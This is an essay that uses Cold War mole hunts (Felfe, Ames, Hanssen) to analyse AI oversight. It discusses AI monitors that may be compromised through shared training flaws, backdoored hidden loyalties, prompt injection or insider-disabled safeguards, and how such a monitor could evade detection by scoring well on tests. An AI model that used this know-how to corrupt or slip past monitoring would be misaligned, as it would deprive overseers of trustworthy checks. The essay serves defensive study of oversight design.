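# What Counterintelligence Teaches About Oversight When Some Overseers May Be Compromised

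## The problem of checking the checkers

Counterintelligence is the work of finding and defeating hostile intelligence activity, including spies inside one's own service. The officers who do this work belong to the service too, so any of them might be a spy. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem. They use AI models to watch other AI models and employ people to watch both, and any of these watchers could be serving someone else's purposes. Here, "overseer" means any person, AI model or tool whose job is to check the work of another.

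Heinz Felfe worked for West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND (called the Gehlen Organization until 1956), for ten years from 1951, and for six of them he was deputy chief of the section that countered Soviet espionage. Throughout, he was also an agent of the KGB, the Soviet security service. *KGB Exploitation of Heinz Felfe*, a declassified CIA study, describes how this affected the BND's efforts to find spies among its own staff. In June 1954 the KGB planted a report where West German police would find it. The report contained so much accurate detail about one of the BND's field bases that the KGB must have had a source there. The BND opened an inquiry, in which Felfe played an important role. A year later suspicion fell on Ludwig Albert, a senior officer at the base who had been accusing Felfe of working for the Soviets. Albert killed himself after his arrest, and evidence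 in his home confirmed that he had been a Soviet agent too. The study acknowledges that hard evidence is lacking, but suggests that the KGB gave Albert up partly to protect Felfe, who was the more valuable agent.

In March 1959 Michał Goleniewski, a Polish intelligence officer who secretly reported to the CIA, sent word that two members of a BND group that had visited the United States in 1956 were KGB agents. He did not know their names. The CIA began to follow Felfe and tapped his telephone, but to protect Goleniewski it told the BND nothing for almost two years. When Reinhard Gehlen, the BND's head, heard of the lead in February 1961, he agreed at once that the main suspect was Felfe, until then his favourite case officer. Felfe was arrested that November.

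Felfe was a penetration, or mole, which is a member of an organisation who secretly works for its adversary. A mole hunt is an internal search for a suspected mole. A defector is an officer of a hostile service who changes sides and brings information. Petr Deryabin of the KGB defected in 1954. He knew that the KGB had two agents in Gehlen's service, code-named Peter and Paul, but not who they were. A double agent pretends to work for one service while another controls him. Felfe owed his reputation to a double agent, an East German publisher with the BND code name LENA. The BND believed that LENA was deceiving the KGB on its behalf, but the KGB controlled him all along. LENA supplied detailed facts about the KGB's headquarters in East Berlin and exposed several genuine Soviet agents, which made Felfe look highly skilled.

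A provocation is a false defector or volunteer whom the adversary sends to deceive. In 1959 and 1960 the KGB steered a woman toward the BND. She claimed to be the mistress of a Soviet military intelligence officer and hinted that he might be open to recruitment. By the time her handlers came to doubt her bona fides, that is, whether she was who she said she was and free of the adversary's control, German and American services had worked together on the case for six months, and Felfe had simply let all of them brief him. Accurate information does not establish a source's bona fides, since much of what LENA reported was true.

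### Agencies and cases

Six agencies dominate the Cold War record. In the United States the CIA collects intelligence abroad and the FBI hunts spies at home. Britain divides the work in much the same way between MI6, the foreign service, and MI5, the internal one. The Soviet KGB did both jobs and also investigated its colleagues in the GRU, the intelligence arm of the Soviet military. (The KGB took that name only in 1954, but it is simplest to use it for its predecessors too.)

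Cram (1993), in *Of Moles and Molehunters*, reviewed the literature on most of the main cases. In order of date, with a few later ones added:

- 1961: A British court convicts George Blake, an MI6 officer, of spying for the Soviets.
- 1961: West Germany arrests Felfe.
- 1961: Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer, defects and warns of moles in Western services.
- 1962: The KGB arrests Oleg Penkovsky, a GRU colonel who had been spying for Britain and the United States.
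- 1963: Kim Philby, once head of MI6's anti-Soviet section, flees to Moscow.
- 1963: British mole hunters begin to investigate two leaders of MI5, Graham Mitchell and Roger Hollis. Later reviews find no evidence against them.
- 1964: Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, defects, and the CIA splits over his bona fides.
- 1964: Anthony Blunt, a wartime MI5 officer, confesses to having been a Soviet agent. The public learns of it in 1979.
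- 1972: Canada's security service dismisses Leslie James Bennett as a suspected mole, without substantial evidence.
- 1974: The CIA dismisses James Angleton, its chief of counterintelligence.
- 1984: The FBI arrests Karl Koecher, who had penetrated the CIA for Czechoslovak intelligence.
- 1985: Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer, flees to the Soviet Union.
- 1994: The FBI arrests Aldrich Ames, a KGB mole in the CIA.
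- 2001: The FBI arrests Robert Hanssen, a mole in its own counterintelligence division.

### An AI oversight arrangement

*Loss of Oversight*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes three ways AI developers check their models: auditing them before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating after an incident. Monitoring now involves the most overseers, and Anthropic has described one monitoring arrangement in enough detail to analyze.

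Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, an AI model that runs commands and edits files on a user's computer. It originally asked for the user's permission before each such step. Users approve 93% of these requests, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time many stop reading closely what they approve. So Anthropic put a second model between the working model and the computer. Steps that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, skip this check, as do edits inside the user's own project, which can be reviewed later in the project's change history. Everything else goes to the second model, which is a monitor, meaning an AI model that reads another model's actions or reasoning and raises alarms. The monitor first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the steps it has flagged. A separate filter scans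 the files, web pages and command results that the working model takes in, and attaches a warning to any apparent attempt to hijack it. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, the system stops and calls in the user. Anthropic made this system the standard setting for its individual and team plans in August 2026, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

OpenAI's internal system reviews activity after it happens. When OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents* appeared in March 2026, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then the company's most powerful model. It read 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, including the written reasoning of the models it monitored, and the more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over five months and tens of millions of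 sessions, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing the system. Anthropic monitors some kinds of internal traffic in full and samples others. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's pipeline sends about 50 sessions a week to a human reader.

The people at the end of these pipelines see very little beyond what a monitor has picked out for them, and they rely on logs kept by another tool. Felfe's colleagues were in the same position. He had signed out all the files on one of his operations, so the BND's security officers could not review it. When one of them got into his safe in July 1961, he found that nothing had happened in the operation for a year, though Felfe had led everybody to believe otherwise.

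### How an overseer becomes compromised

A compromised overseer serves something other than the organisation it works for, or can be steered from outside it. An AI monitor can become compromised without any adversary. If it comes from the same family as the model it watches, both may have picked up the same flaw in training, and the monitor may then approve what it should stop. Readers raised this concern with OpenAI, whose monitor was watching copies of itself. An OpenAI researcher agreed that it was a concern but said that several monitors, including some older models, review every session. This helps only to the extent that the monitors differ. One reader pointed out that small versions of a model learn from the large one through distillation and may inherit its flaws.

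A hidden loyalty is a deliberate version of the same thing. Someone with access to training could teach a monitor to work properly unless a particular signal appears. In a personal note to the summary of Taylor and colleagues' report, its lead author calls present oversight "pretty decent" but makes an exception for isolated backdoors of this kind, which are usually much harder to catch because the model is unaware of them. Questioning such a monitor would therefore be of little use.

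An insider can also tamper with the systems around the model instead of the model itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a single setting, meant only for internal use, switched off both the blocking of dangerous content and the logging in those chats, so reviewers never received the flagged material. This was an accident, but a hostile employee who knew of the setting could have done the same on purpose, and the missing logs would have hidden it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions new controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weakened safeguards, but these may not stop an employee who does so deliberately.

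The text a monitor reads can be hostile. A web page or file may contain instructions for any model that reads it (prompt injection), and a working model may produce persuasive excuses for what it is doing. In Claude Code, Anthropic keeps both away from the monitor by showing it only the user's messages and the bare commands. But this also removes useful context. If the working model tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the monitor cannot tell whether the model looked the job up or made it up.

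Human reviewers can be bribed, deceived or disaffected. Nathan Laatsch worked in the Insider Threat Division of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which looks for employees who might betray secrets. In March 2025, angry at the administration, he wrote to a friendly foreign government offering secrets, and an undercover FBI agent replied in its place. He pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026. ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* reports that a camera recorded him stuffing notes into his socks at his desk. Nothing in the reporting suggests that he used his post to protect other spies, so his case is much milder than Felfe's, but it shows that someone in the checking office can be disloyal. Getting such a job may not be hard either. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 a hostile actor could probably have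 been hired by one of its vendors. Loyal reviewers can also be deceived. Felfe's superior, the BND's head of counterespionage, was loyal and believed what Felfe told him.

### Mistakes and compromise

Most bad decisions by overseers are only mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, the Claude Code monitor let through 17% of 52 risky steps from real sessions, which the working model had attempted out of what the company calls overeagerness. Nobody was steering the monitor, which had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

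Official definitions tend to group deliberate and accidental harm together. The US government's definition of insider threat, which Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) apply to AI models in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". That is sensible for someone who guards secrets, since a document lost through carelessness is still lost. In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, the intelligence scholar Melissa Graves (2026) defines counterintelligence problems more narrowly. She treats a model that invents an answer as an accuracy problem and a model with a software vulnerability as a cybersecurity problem. For her, counterintelligence starts where a system has trusted access, some discretion, and enough influence to shape what the institution sees, while its own workings stay hard to inspect.

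Her test identifies the positions where compromise would matter, but it doesn't address how a compromised overseer's failures differ from an honest one's. Suppose a working model attempts 1,000 dangerous actions, ten of which serve an adversary. An honest monitor that misses 17% at random lets through about 170, including one or two of the ten. A compromised monitor lets through all ten and stops the other 990. Its miss rate is only 1%, so it scores far better on any test that just counts misses. Felfe's record looked good for the same reason. In the affair of the Soviet officer's supposed mistress, the KGB let the West Germans arrest five Soviet military intelligence agents. The services involved were delighted, and the KGB paid Felfe a bonus.

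A low error rate is weak evidence of loyalty. OpenAI's monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported on their own, which suggests that it makes few mistakes but is much weaker evidence that it isn't compromised. A mistake can also become a compromise if a monitor always misses the same kind of action and somebody notices the gap and starts to exploit it.

An organisation in this position can go wrong by trusting a traitor or by suspecting everyone. The BND made the first mistake with Felfe. Albert had denounced him as early as 1953, and in early 1957 a CIA liaison officer worked out a short list of suspects that included him. The BND asked Felfe about his past in the Nazi security service, but let the matter drop when he denied it, though the denial was easy to disprove. Canada's security service made the opposite mistake with Bennett, who lost his job even though he had passed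 his polygraph tests. Cram says the case tore the service apart.

Each error makes the other more likely. The CIA study observes that senior officials often discount what their counterintelligence analysts tell them, and suggests that the analysts may have caused this by raising too many false alarms. Albert, for example, accused so many of his colleagues, and was under enough suspicion himself, that nobody paid attention when he was right.

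## What a compromised overseer can do, and what must be rechecked afterwards

A mole in counterintelligence sees more secrets than most moles do, and so can betray more, because he has to know an operation's details to judge whether it is secure. He also learns whom his colleagues suspect, and he can warn the other side. If his job includes deciding which sources are genuine, his discovery casts doubt on everything his service believed on his word.

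In September 1983 the CIA put Aldrich Ames in charge of the counterintelligence branch of its Soviet division. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found in *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) that he regularly reviewed whether the division's sources were genuine and whether the KGB had discovered any of them. The post gave him access to every CIA operation worldwide that involved a Soviet intelligence officer. On 13 June 1985, two months after he first approached the KGB, he gave it documents that identified more than ten of the best sources the CIA and the FBI had. Edward Lee Howard, who had once trained for a CIA posting in Moscow, was also betraying operations that year, but his betrayals could plausibly explain fewer than half of the more than twenty operations the agency lost.

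Ames later admitted that he gave these sources away partly to protect himself, since they were best placed to tell the CIA about him. A spy in almost any office would have the same motive, but most wouldn't know the sources' names.

### Watching the investigators

Robert Hanssen spied on and off between 1979 and 2001, and he worked in Soviet counterintelligence at the FBI for most of his career. From 1995 he was the FBI's liaison officer at the State Department, where he had a computer connected to the FBI's case system. He used it to search for his own name and address, and for the places where he left packages for the Russians, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003). In the spring of 1999 he came across the FBI's most important Russian espionage case. Investigators were looking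 for the spy who was in fact Hanssen, but they had settled on a CIA officer, whose name Hanssen learned within a day. He decided to warn the Russians to "save" the officer. He went back to spying that year because of this discovery and because he was short of money.

Knowing about the searches may have helped Hanssen decide when to make or break off contact. He broke off contact in December 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and the FBI and CIA were starting a joint mole hunt that he knew about. He said he stopped out of guilt, but the inspector general was sceptical because of the timing.

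His position also gave him excuses. In the early 1990s, as head of a headquarters unit dealing with economic espionage, he broke into the computers of colleagues and supervisors and read highly sensitive files on Soviet counterintelligence. He then grew nervous and reported the break-in himself, presenting it as a demonstration that the FBI's computer security was weak, and nobody questioned him. People expect a counterintelligence officer who is good with computers to notice such weaknesses, but a clerk who had got into the same files would have had more to explain. Later, the FBI's technicians caught him trying to install password-breaking software. He said he had needed it to connect a colour printer, and nobody pursued the matter.

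The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reports in its public summary that between 1985 and 1991 Hanssen gave the KGB an FBI analysis of possible Soviet penetrations. From it, the KGB would have learned how much the FBI suspected and where it was looking. People often say that the FBI also once gave Hanssen the job of studying possible moles in its own ranks, so that he was in effect looking for himself. The summary doesn't report that assignment or suggest that he shaped the FBI's conclusions.

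### Warnings and false trails

Kim Philby, a Soviet agent, had run MI6's anti-Soviet section before MI6 sent him to Washington as its representative in 1949. Royden (2011), in *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"*, counts 113 recorded visits by Philby to the CIA over the next two years. He met James Angleton, who later ran the agency's counterintelligence, on 22 of them. Philby also knew about VENONA, the American project to decipher wartime messages between Moscow and its intelligence officers abroad. When the decrypts began to point towards one of the other Soviet agents in British service, Philby warned the two in most danger, Donald Maclean and Guy Burgess. Both fled to the Soviet Union in 1951.

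The warning ended Philby's career. Burgess had been living with him and had attended almost every party the Philbys gave for CIA staff, so suspicion fell on Philby at once. The CIA formally asked MI6 to withdraw him, and he resigned that July. But the British did not pursue the case very hard, and it stayed unresolved until he fled to Moscow twelve years later.

The KGB took a similar risk with Ames. It arrested so many of the people he had named, so quickly, that the CIA was bound to look for a leak. His handlers told him that they regretted this but that their political leaders had felt they had little choice. When a service acts on a mole's information, it can reveal to the other side that someone has talked. This somewhat limits what a mole among the checkers can do, since the more he uses what he knows, the easier he is to find.

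An adversary can get around this limit by giving the investigators another explanation. The KGB knew from Ames which Soviet officials were working for the CIA, so it could choose what those officials heard. It told some of them false stories about why others had been arrested, and they passed these on to the CIA in good faith before being arrested themselves. It had a source who was already under arrest contact someone in the United States as if nothing were wrong. It spread word among its own officers that Howard was mainly to blame. In June 1988 it had an officer tell the CIA that five of the cases Ames had betrayed had failed because the sources or their American handlers were clumsy. The CIA spent much of the next two years analyzing that message.

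By late 1986 some CIA officers had noticed that these stories might be part of a pattern. But the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found no sign that recognising the ploy brought them closer to asking whom it was meant to protect.

There is less evidence that Ames or Hanssen personally steered the inquiries. Ames spent three years of the hunt in Rome. The FBI fixated on a CIA officer of its own accord, largely, according to the inspector general, because it was reluctant to think that the mole might work for the FBI. Felfe, who took part in the BND's inquiry into its leaking field base, is a much clearer case of an overseer influencing the investigation.

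### Control of the evidence

On 1 August 1985 Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB colonel, defected to the United States. He was one of the most important defectors the CIA had ever had, and his information led it to Howard. Ames, one of the three CIA officers who questioned Yurchenko, took part in twenty sessions in August and September, sometimes alone with him, and told the KGB everything Yurchenko said.

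As far as anyone knows, Yurchenko had never heard of Ames's treason. If he had, he might have first mentioned it to Ames while the two were alone, and Ames would have written the only account of the conversation. No evidence suggests that Ames falsified anything from these debriefings, but the CIA could no longer take his word for what had happened in the ones he conducted alone.

Ames also wrote the record of his own contacts with the Soviets. His superiors had approved his lunches with a Soviet embassy diplomat, whom he was supposed to assess as a possible source. The diplomat was carrying packages between Ames and the KGB. One CIA official later explained that Ames had to make the case look good enough to continue, but not so good that somebody else would want to take it over. In July 1985 he stopped filing reports. The FBI asked the CIA for them two or three times but never got them.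 The senior managers who knew how sensitive his main job was did not know about the lunches, and said afterwards that they would have forbidden them.

People had doubts about Ames well before his arrest. In 1984 the CIA's counterintelligence staff recommended moving him to a less sensitive post because he was about to marry a foreigner. The head of operations agreed, but there is no record that anyone acted on it. When Ames came back from Rome in 1989, the chief of the Soviet division said he would not take him. Ames got a job there anyway, and nobody could later remember how. Mole hunters had noticed his spending by late that year, but from 1990 to 1991 he still worked in the Counterintelligence Center, the part of the CIA responsible for finding moles.

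Neither Ames nor Hanssen was careful. The CIA's inspector general noted that Ames left classified files on a subway train and carried documents out of the building in shopping bags. Hanssen deposited KGB cash in an account in his own name, a block from FBI headquarters. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that Hanssen lasted so long because FBI security was so poor, not because he was unusually clever. The powers of his position therefore don't explain everything he got away with. A well-run FBI would have reviewed the log of his searches, which the case system could keep, and he would have had great difficulty explaining his repeated searches for his own address.

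### Working out the damage

A damage assessment is the review a service carries out after finding a compromise, to establish what it has lost and which past judgments it can no longer rely on. An independent team spent about a year and a half on the Ames assessment.

A recheck naturally starts with what the spy saw. His own account is useful but can't settle the question. Ames acknowledged giving the Soviets information on more than a hundred cases, but he'd had access to several hundred other operations and said he could not remember which of these he had passed on. The safe assumption is that everything a spy had access to was compromised, but investigators need a record of his access to know what that includes. There could be no such record for Philby. Many of his meetings with Angleton ran on into long lunches over cocktails, and Angleton either kept no notes of their conversations or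 destroyed them later.

It is harder to say what the spy influenced. This includes the cases he judged himself and whatever other people did with information that the adversary could tamper with because of him. The team needed dates for this, and it covered the period from January 1985, three months before Ames first walked into the Soviet embassy, to his arrest in February 1994.

The team then had to decide which judgments to reopen, since nobody could go back over nine years of reporting on the Soviet Union. The CIA's *Meeting on Support to the Ames Damage Assessment* (1995), a memo of a meeting with representatives of the military intelligence services, describes its method. The team asked the services only for reports that had had a major effect on programmes, policies or doctrine, and suggested looking at big weapons purchases. It would then check the files of the sources Ames had betrayed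 for adulterated reporting after the betrayal. Finally, it would work out with the readers what difference the bad reports had made.

This approach puts the effort where the stakes are highest, but it relies on readers to remember what influenced them. Someone at the meeting pointed out that a report is sometimes hard to recognise by its title. The approach also tends to miss reports that each mattered little but all leaned the same way, which a patient adversary might well prefer to send.

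The last step is to decide whom to warn. In Ames's case, this meant other American agencies and friendly foreign services, whose agents he had also betrayed, and the people who had been reading reports from sources under KGB control. The team found that the CIA had known about part of the problem with these reports for years and had kept it from their readers.

### The tainted reports

On 31 October 1995 the CIA's director, John Deutch, published the main findings in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* (Deutch, 1995). He was most troubled that readers had received some very sensitive reports without being told that the CIA knew or suspected the KGB was controlling the sources. The CIA's rules allowed it to pass on information from such sources if it clearly said what they were. This is reasonable, because much of what a controlled source reports may be true, as with LENA,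 and a reader who knows where a report comes from can still learn something from it.

That first statement contained no numbers, but Deutch gave some in December. Risen's *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies* reports that, by Deutch's account, the CIA had sent out 35 reports from Soviet double agents without properly saying so, and another 60 from agents it had suspicions about. Three of these 95 went to the president. A month earlier Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate committee, had said that eleven reached presidents. The team had started from about 900 reports and had not examined everything that came from a suspect source, so 95 is best read as a minimum.

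Ames made it possible for the KGB to take control of the sources, but loyal CIA officers sent these reports without the warnings, some of them apparently believing they could tell the true material from the false. The suspicions went back to 1986. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later said that the CIA's operations directorate "either failed to inform or misinformed" its readers, and that the agency did little to check whether its Soviet sources were telling the truth, even after several of the people Ames had betrayed were dead.

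Officials and politicians still dispute how much harm the reports did. Specter said they had inflated American estimates of Soviet strength and might have cost billions of dollars in unnecessary weapons. Intelligence officials replied that the Pentagon would never buy a weapon on the word of one spy. The State and Defense departments concluded in preliminary studies that the reports had played no significant part in any decision on policy, doctrine or budgets. Deutch said the effect ranged from negligible to "measurable, but only on the margin", depending on the programme. But he also told Congress that the tainted material "had a substantial role in shaping the debate" (quoted in Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence*, 1996).

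These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the departments asked whether any decision had depended on the reports. Big decisions rarely depend on any one report, so the answer was likely to be no even if the reports had distorted people's general picture of the Soviet military. The departments were also judging their own past decisions and had little incentive to find that they had wasted money. Specter's claim of billions remains unproven, but the departments' studies are weak evidence that the reports did no harm.

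By the time all this came out, eleven of the twelve officers the CIA's inspector general named as responsible had already retired. Deutch reprimanded the twelfth. He also set up a review of sensitive reports from human sources and gave it to the National Intelligence Council, which is outside the operations directorate that had omitted the warnings.

### When the reviewer is an AI model

If an AI developer finds that a model it has used as a reviewer for six months was compromised, the steps are much the same, beginning with preserving the evidence. Once the FBI had identified Hanssen, it offered him a senior job at headquarters so that it could watch him while it built its case. A developer has an easier choice, because it can save an exact copy of the model, with its instructions and settings, and take the original out of service the same day.

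How far back to recheck depends on how the compromise came about. If a hostile web page hijacked the reviewer, the damage may be confined to one session. If an employee changed a setting, the damage starts with that change. A flaw from training is worse, because it affects every copy of the model since its release and perhaps related models as well. If nobody can establish when the compromise began, the developer would have to go back to the last version that someone had checked by other means, and allow a margin, as the Ames team did.

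A reviewer that reads code and other models' reasoning will have seen passwords, unreleased work and the rules for what raises an alarm. Unlike Ames, it may have had no way to pass any of this on, so the developer needs to check where its output went and who could read it. The passwords are easy to change whether or not they leaked. The alarm rules and test cases are harder to replace, but anyone who controlled the reviewer may know them by now.

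Then there are the past approvals. Say the reviewer passed 100,000 actions, and ten of those were ones it let through on an adversary's behalf. If the developer picks 1,000 at random and checks them again, the chance that the sample contains even one of the ten is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

Random checks work well for estimating how often an honest reviewer makes mistakes, but they are a poor way to find a few deliberate ones, so a clean sample would mean almost nothing. It is better to start, as the Ames team did, with whatever an adversary would most have wanted. For an AI developer, that probably means changes to access rights, logging, training code and the monitoring system itself, and anything that nobody can undo. The alarms that the reviewer dismissed also need rechecking, as do the ones it raised, given that the KGB may have sacrificed Albert partly to protect Felfe.

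The developer can also run the saved inputs through a different reviewer and look at every action that the old one allowed and the new one would stop. The CIA had no equivalent. Most of the disagreements will be ordinary mistakes, since even Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code let through 17% of the risky steps in one test. Somebody will have to read the disagreements to find any that were caused by the compromise. The second reviewer must be different enough from the first that it doesn't share the same flaw.

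Training data is harder to recheck. Developers use models to filter the data that other models learn from, and a compromised filter can do harm by letting bad examples in or by throwing good ones out. The developer can search the finished dataset for bad examples, but it won't find the good ones that were removed, such as an example of a model admitting a mistake. It can find those gaps only if it kept the rejected material, so that it can run another filter over the original pool and compare the results.

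For models that the reviewer graded, the remedy depends largely on how the developer used the grades. If it used them only to measure a finished model, it can repeat the tests with another grader. If it used them as training rewards, they shaped the model's behavior, and correcting the scores won't change that. The developer may have to go back to a version from before that training. If a graded model has reviewed others, the same questions apply to everything it approved.

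Rechecking a compromised reviewer's work could take a long time. The Ames team had a similar problem with the CIA's Soviet sources. It treated reports from sources Ames had admitted betraying as suspect, even though some were probably accurate, and generally accepted reports from sources who seemed untouched. The hard arguments were about the sources he might have betrayed. A developer could likewise sort its models by whether the compromised reviewer supplied all, some or none of their training grades. It would probably spend most of its effort on the models for which the reviewer supplied some.

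The people who rely on those models need to hear about it before the sorting is finished. Of the 95 reports in the CIA affair, 60 came from agents who were only under suspicion, and the readers of those reports deserved a warning too. Warning people about a model would mean telling the teams and customers who use it which parts of its training or which test results are in question. Some would stop using a model that turns out to be sound. That is a real drawback, and the CIA officers who left off their warnings seem to have had a similar worry about intelligence they thought was good.

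Rechecking depends on records that the developer began keeping before anything went wrong. For each decision, it needs the exact version of the reviewer, everything the reviewer was shown, the verdict, and what happened next. The records must also show which model filtered each dataset and which model supplied each grade. The logs must be stored where neither the reviewer nor the people who run it can alter them, and no single switch may turn off both the logs and the safeguards, as one did for the contractor chats at Anthropic. Keeping all these records is expensive and also risky, since a full log of what a reviewer saw contains secrets that someone else could steal.

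The FBI learned in late 1986 that the Soviets had arrested Valeriy Martynov and Sergey Motorin, two KGB officers who were its most important Soviet sources. Both Ames and Hanssen had betrayed them. A six-person task force tried to list everyone in the FBI who had known about the two men, but couldn't because the FBI had controlled its documents so badly. The task force therefore investigated nobody. In September 1987 it reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI.

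## Finding the source of a leak from what was lost

The FBI task force was trying to do what intelligence services usually do after losses they can't explain. They list the cases that failed and set aside those with a known cause. Then they find out who knew about the rest and look for independent evidence against those people, such as unexplained money or unreported meetings. They need this evidence because most of the people who knew about a case were supposed to know.

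Working back from what was lost eventually led the CIA and the FBI to Aldrich Ames. When the FBI used this method to look for the spy who turned out to be Robert Hanssen, it led to an innocent man.

### The losses of 1985 and 1986

In September 1985 the CIA learned that the KGB had arrested one of its sources in Moscow. By January 1986 it knew of two more arrests, and the Soviets later executed all three. Edward Lee Howard, the former CIA trainee who had just fled the country, had not known about any of the three sources.

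It was hard to tell which cases belonged on the list of betrayed sources. In November 1986 the head of counterintelligence in the CIA's Soviet division counted 45 Soviet and East European cases that were compromised or showed signs of trouble. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that by mid-1988 the CIA had settled on 16 recruited sources lost in 1985 and 1986. A source can fall silent because he is ill or has lost his nerve. If investigators wrongly count him as betrayed, they may clear a guilty officer because that officer never knew about him.

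The CIA considered three explanations, according to its Inspector General: mistakes by the sources or their handlers, a break-in at its Moscow station or into its communications, and a mole. Early in 1986 a senior official reviewed the lost cases at the request of the CIA's director, William Casey, and found problems in each that could account for its failure. These problems were weaker evidence of error than they seemed, because most operations contain mistakes and people notice them once the operation has failed. Mistakes also couldn't explain why so many cases failed together. By 1988 the FBI knew that the losses were far higher than in any earlier two-year period, according to the Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997).

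The break-in theory seemed to gain support in December 1986, when Clayton Lonetree, a Marine who had guarded the Moscow embassy, confessed to a relationship with the KGB. Another guard told investigators that Lonetree had let the KGB into the building. The CIA's four-person task force spent months on this lead before the other guard retracted his statement and Lonetree denied letting anyone in. By the end of August 1987, most of the team had given up on the theory. Ames was following the case from Rome, and in September he wrote to the KGB that it would draw attention away from him.

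That left Howard, who certainly knew about three of the 16 lost sources and might have known about seven more. He could not have known about the remaining six, since the CIA had dismissed him in 1983 and some of the cases began later. So even if he had betrayed the other ten, somebody or something else had caused those six losses.

Those six were the best for narrowing down suspects, because an officer who had never heard of one of Howard's three could still be guilty of all the rest. Assuming that one person caused every other loss is also risky. Howard, Ames and Hanssen were all betraying American sources in 1985, including some of the same people. If two moles have each betrayed half of the cases on a list, a search for someone who knew about all of them may clear both. The CIA Inspector General found that Ames had access to all the compromised cases, while the Justice Department's review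 found that he had access to nearly all of them. If the review is right, a rule requiring access to every case would have excluded him.

### From access to a name

In theory, six cases should narrow the field a great deal. Suppose an innocent officer has an even chance of knowing about each case, and knowing about one makes him no likelier to know about another. The chance that he knows about all six is:

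(1/2)⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%

Out of 1,000 innocent officers, about 16 would know about all six.

Real access lists overlap far more, because access comes with a job. A branch chief sees most of what passes through the branch, and so does the clerk who files its cables, so someone who knows about one case probably knows about the next. In the most extreme version, half the officers know about every case and the other half know about none. A randomly chosen officer still has an even chance of knowing about any particular case, but 500 out of 1,000 know about all six.

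In 1991 two CIA officers and two FBI employees formed a joint team to reopen the search. By August they had a list of 198 CIA employees with access to the compromised cases. If access had been spread as in the first calculation, only about three of the 198 would have known about all of any six cases. The team's final report, in March 1993, listed about 40 employees with broad access to the lost cases.

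The FBI was worse off. Its task force never managed to list everyone who had known about the bureau's two lost sources, but estimated that as many as 250 people in the Washington field office alone probably had. The task force turned to explanations outside the FBI, mainly at the CIA, and left out of its final report that it had done essentially no investigation of FBI colleagues.

The joint team cut its 198 names to 29 for priority attention, which its members admitted was more art than science. The CIA members knew many of the people and looked for problem officers or ones who gave them "some kind of vibes", while the FBI members mostly went by access. Ames was on everybody's list, but some members suspected others more. When the team interviewed him in November 1991, supposedly about how paperwork had moved around the office, he twice mentioned that he had once left his safe unlocked.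 He was probably offering an innocent explanation for the losses, but this made the team more suspicious.

Ames's money set him apart. In November 1989 a colleague told the CIA's Counterintelligence Center that Ames, who had been short of money before his posting to Rome, now seemed rich. An investigator found that he had bought a $540,000 house with no sign of a mortgage and made three cash transactions totaling about $50,000. But Ames had told people that his wife's family in Colombia was wealthy, and in July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that the family was well off. Smuggling drugs or emeralds could also have explained the money.

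In June 1992 the CIA finally wrote to Ames's banks and credit card companies. That August a team member compiling a chronology of Ames's activities compared his deposits with the files on his lunches with Sergey Chuvakhin, the Soviet diplomat who was secretly carrying his packages. Ames had usually deposited large sums of cash on the next business day after a lunch. Money from rich in-laws might explain the size of the deposits but not their timing. Suppose an innocent man deposits cash on one business day in ten, at random. The chance that he does so on the business day after each of four particular lunches is 1 in 10,000.

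The team compiled a chronology only for Ames, examined only his finances and searched the operations directorate's records only for him, so it couldn't know how odd the other 28 would have looked under the same scrutiny. This hardly mattered because the match was so strong, but it would have mattered with weaker evidence, since almost anyone looks a little strange after months of close study.

### Why it took so long

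The records that exposed Ames existed by 1987 or 1988, but nobody asked for them until the summer of 1992. The Justice Department's inspector general thought that a joint inquiry in 1987 or 1988 would probably have made Ames a suspect. That seems fair, since checking 40 people for unexplained wealth is not a huge task. But the CIA's original task force had no trained investigators, drew up no formal list of suspects and never fully compared the lost cases with those that had survived. CIA managers kept the task force small so that a mole would be less likely to hear of it.

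For several years one man did most of the investigating. In 1988 he looked into an employee of the CIA's Soviet division whose spending far exceeded their salary, and after about a year he established that the money came from a spouse's inheritance. He also pursued a vague report that the KGB had penetrated a different CIA office. He reviewed 90 people there and identified ten suspects, but complained that there were so many "problem personalities" that nobody stood out.

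The tip about Ames's wealth reached this investigator. In January 1990 he left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over. When he came back, his superiors sent him abroad to question a source about the other office, and then to Berlin to see what the newly opened East German files contained. In August a defector described a KGB recruit in the Soviet division from the 1970s, and the CIA and the FBI spent more than a year on the lead before they judged it unreliable. Ames passed a polygraph in 1991, and that autumn the investigators put his case on hold. In October the new joint team lost time on another report of a mole, which a CIA officer had probably made up to advance his career or for money.

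Several of these leads were worth checking, but it was a mistake to have one person check them one at a time while the bank records went unexamined. The CIA Inspector General estimated that the stalled financial inquiry alone delayed the identification of Ames by at least two years.

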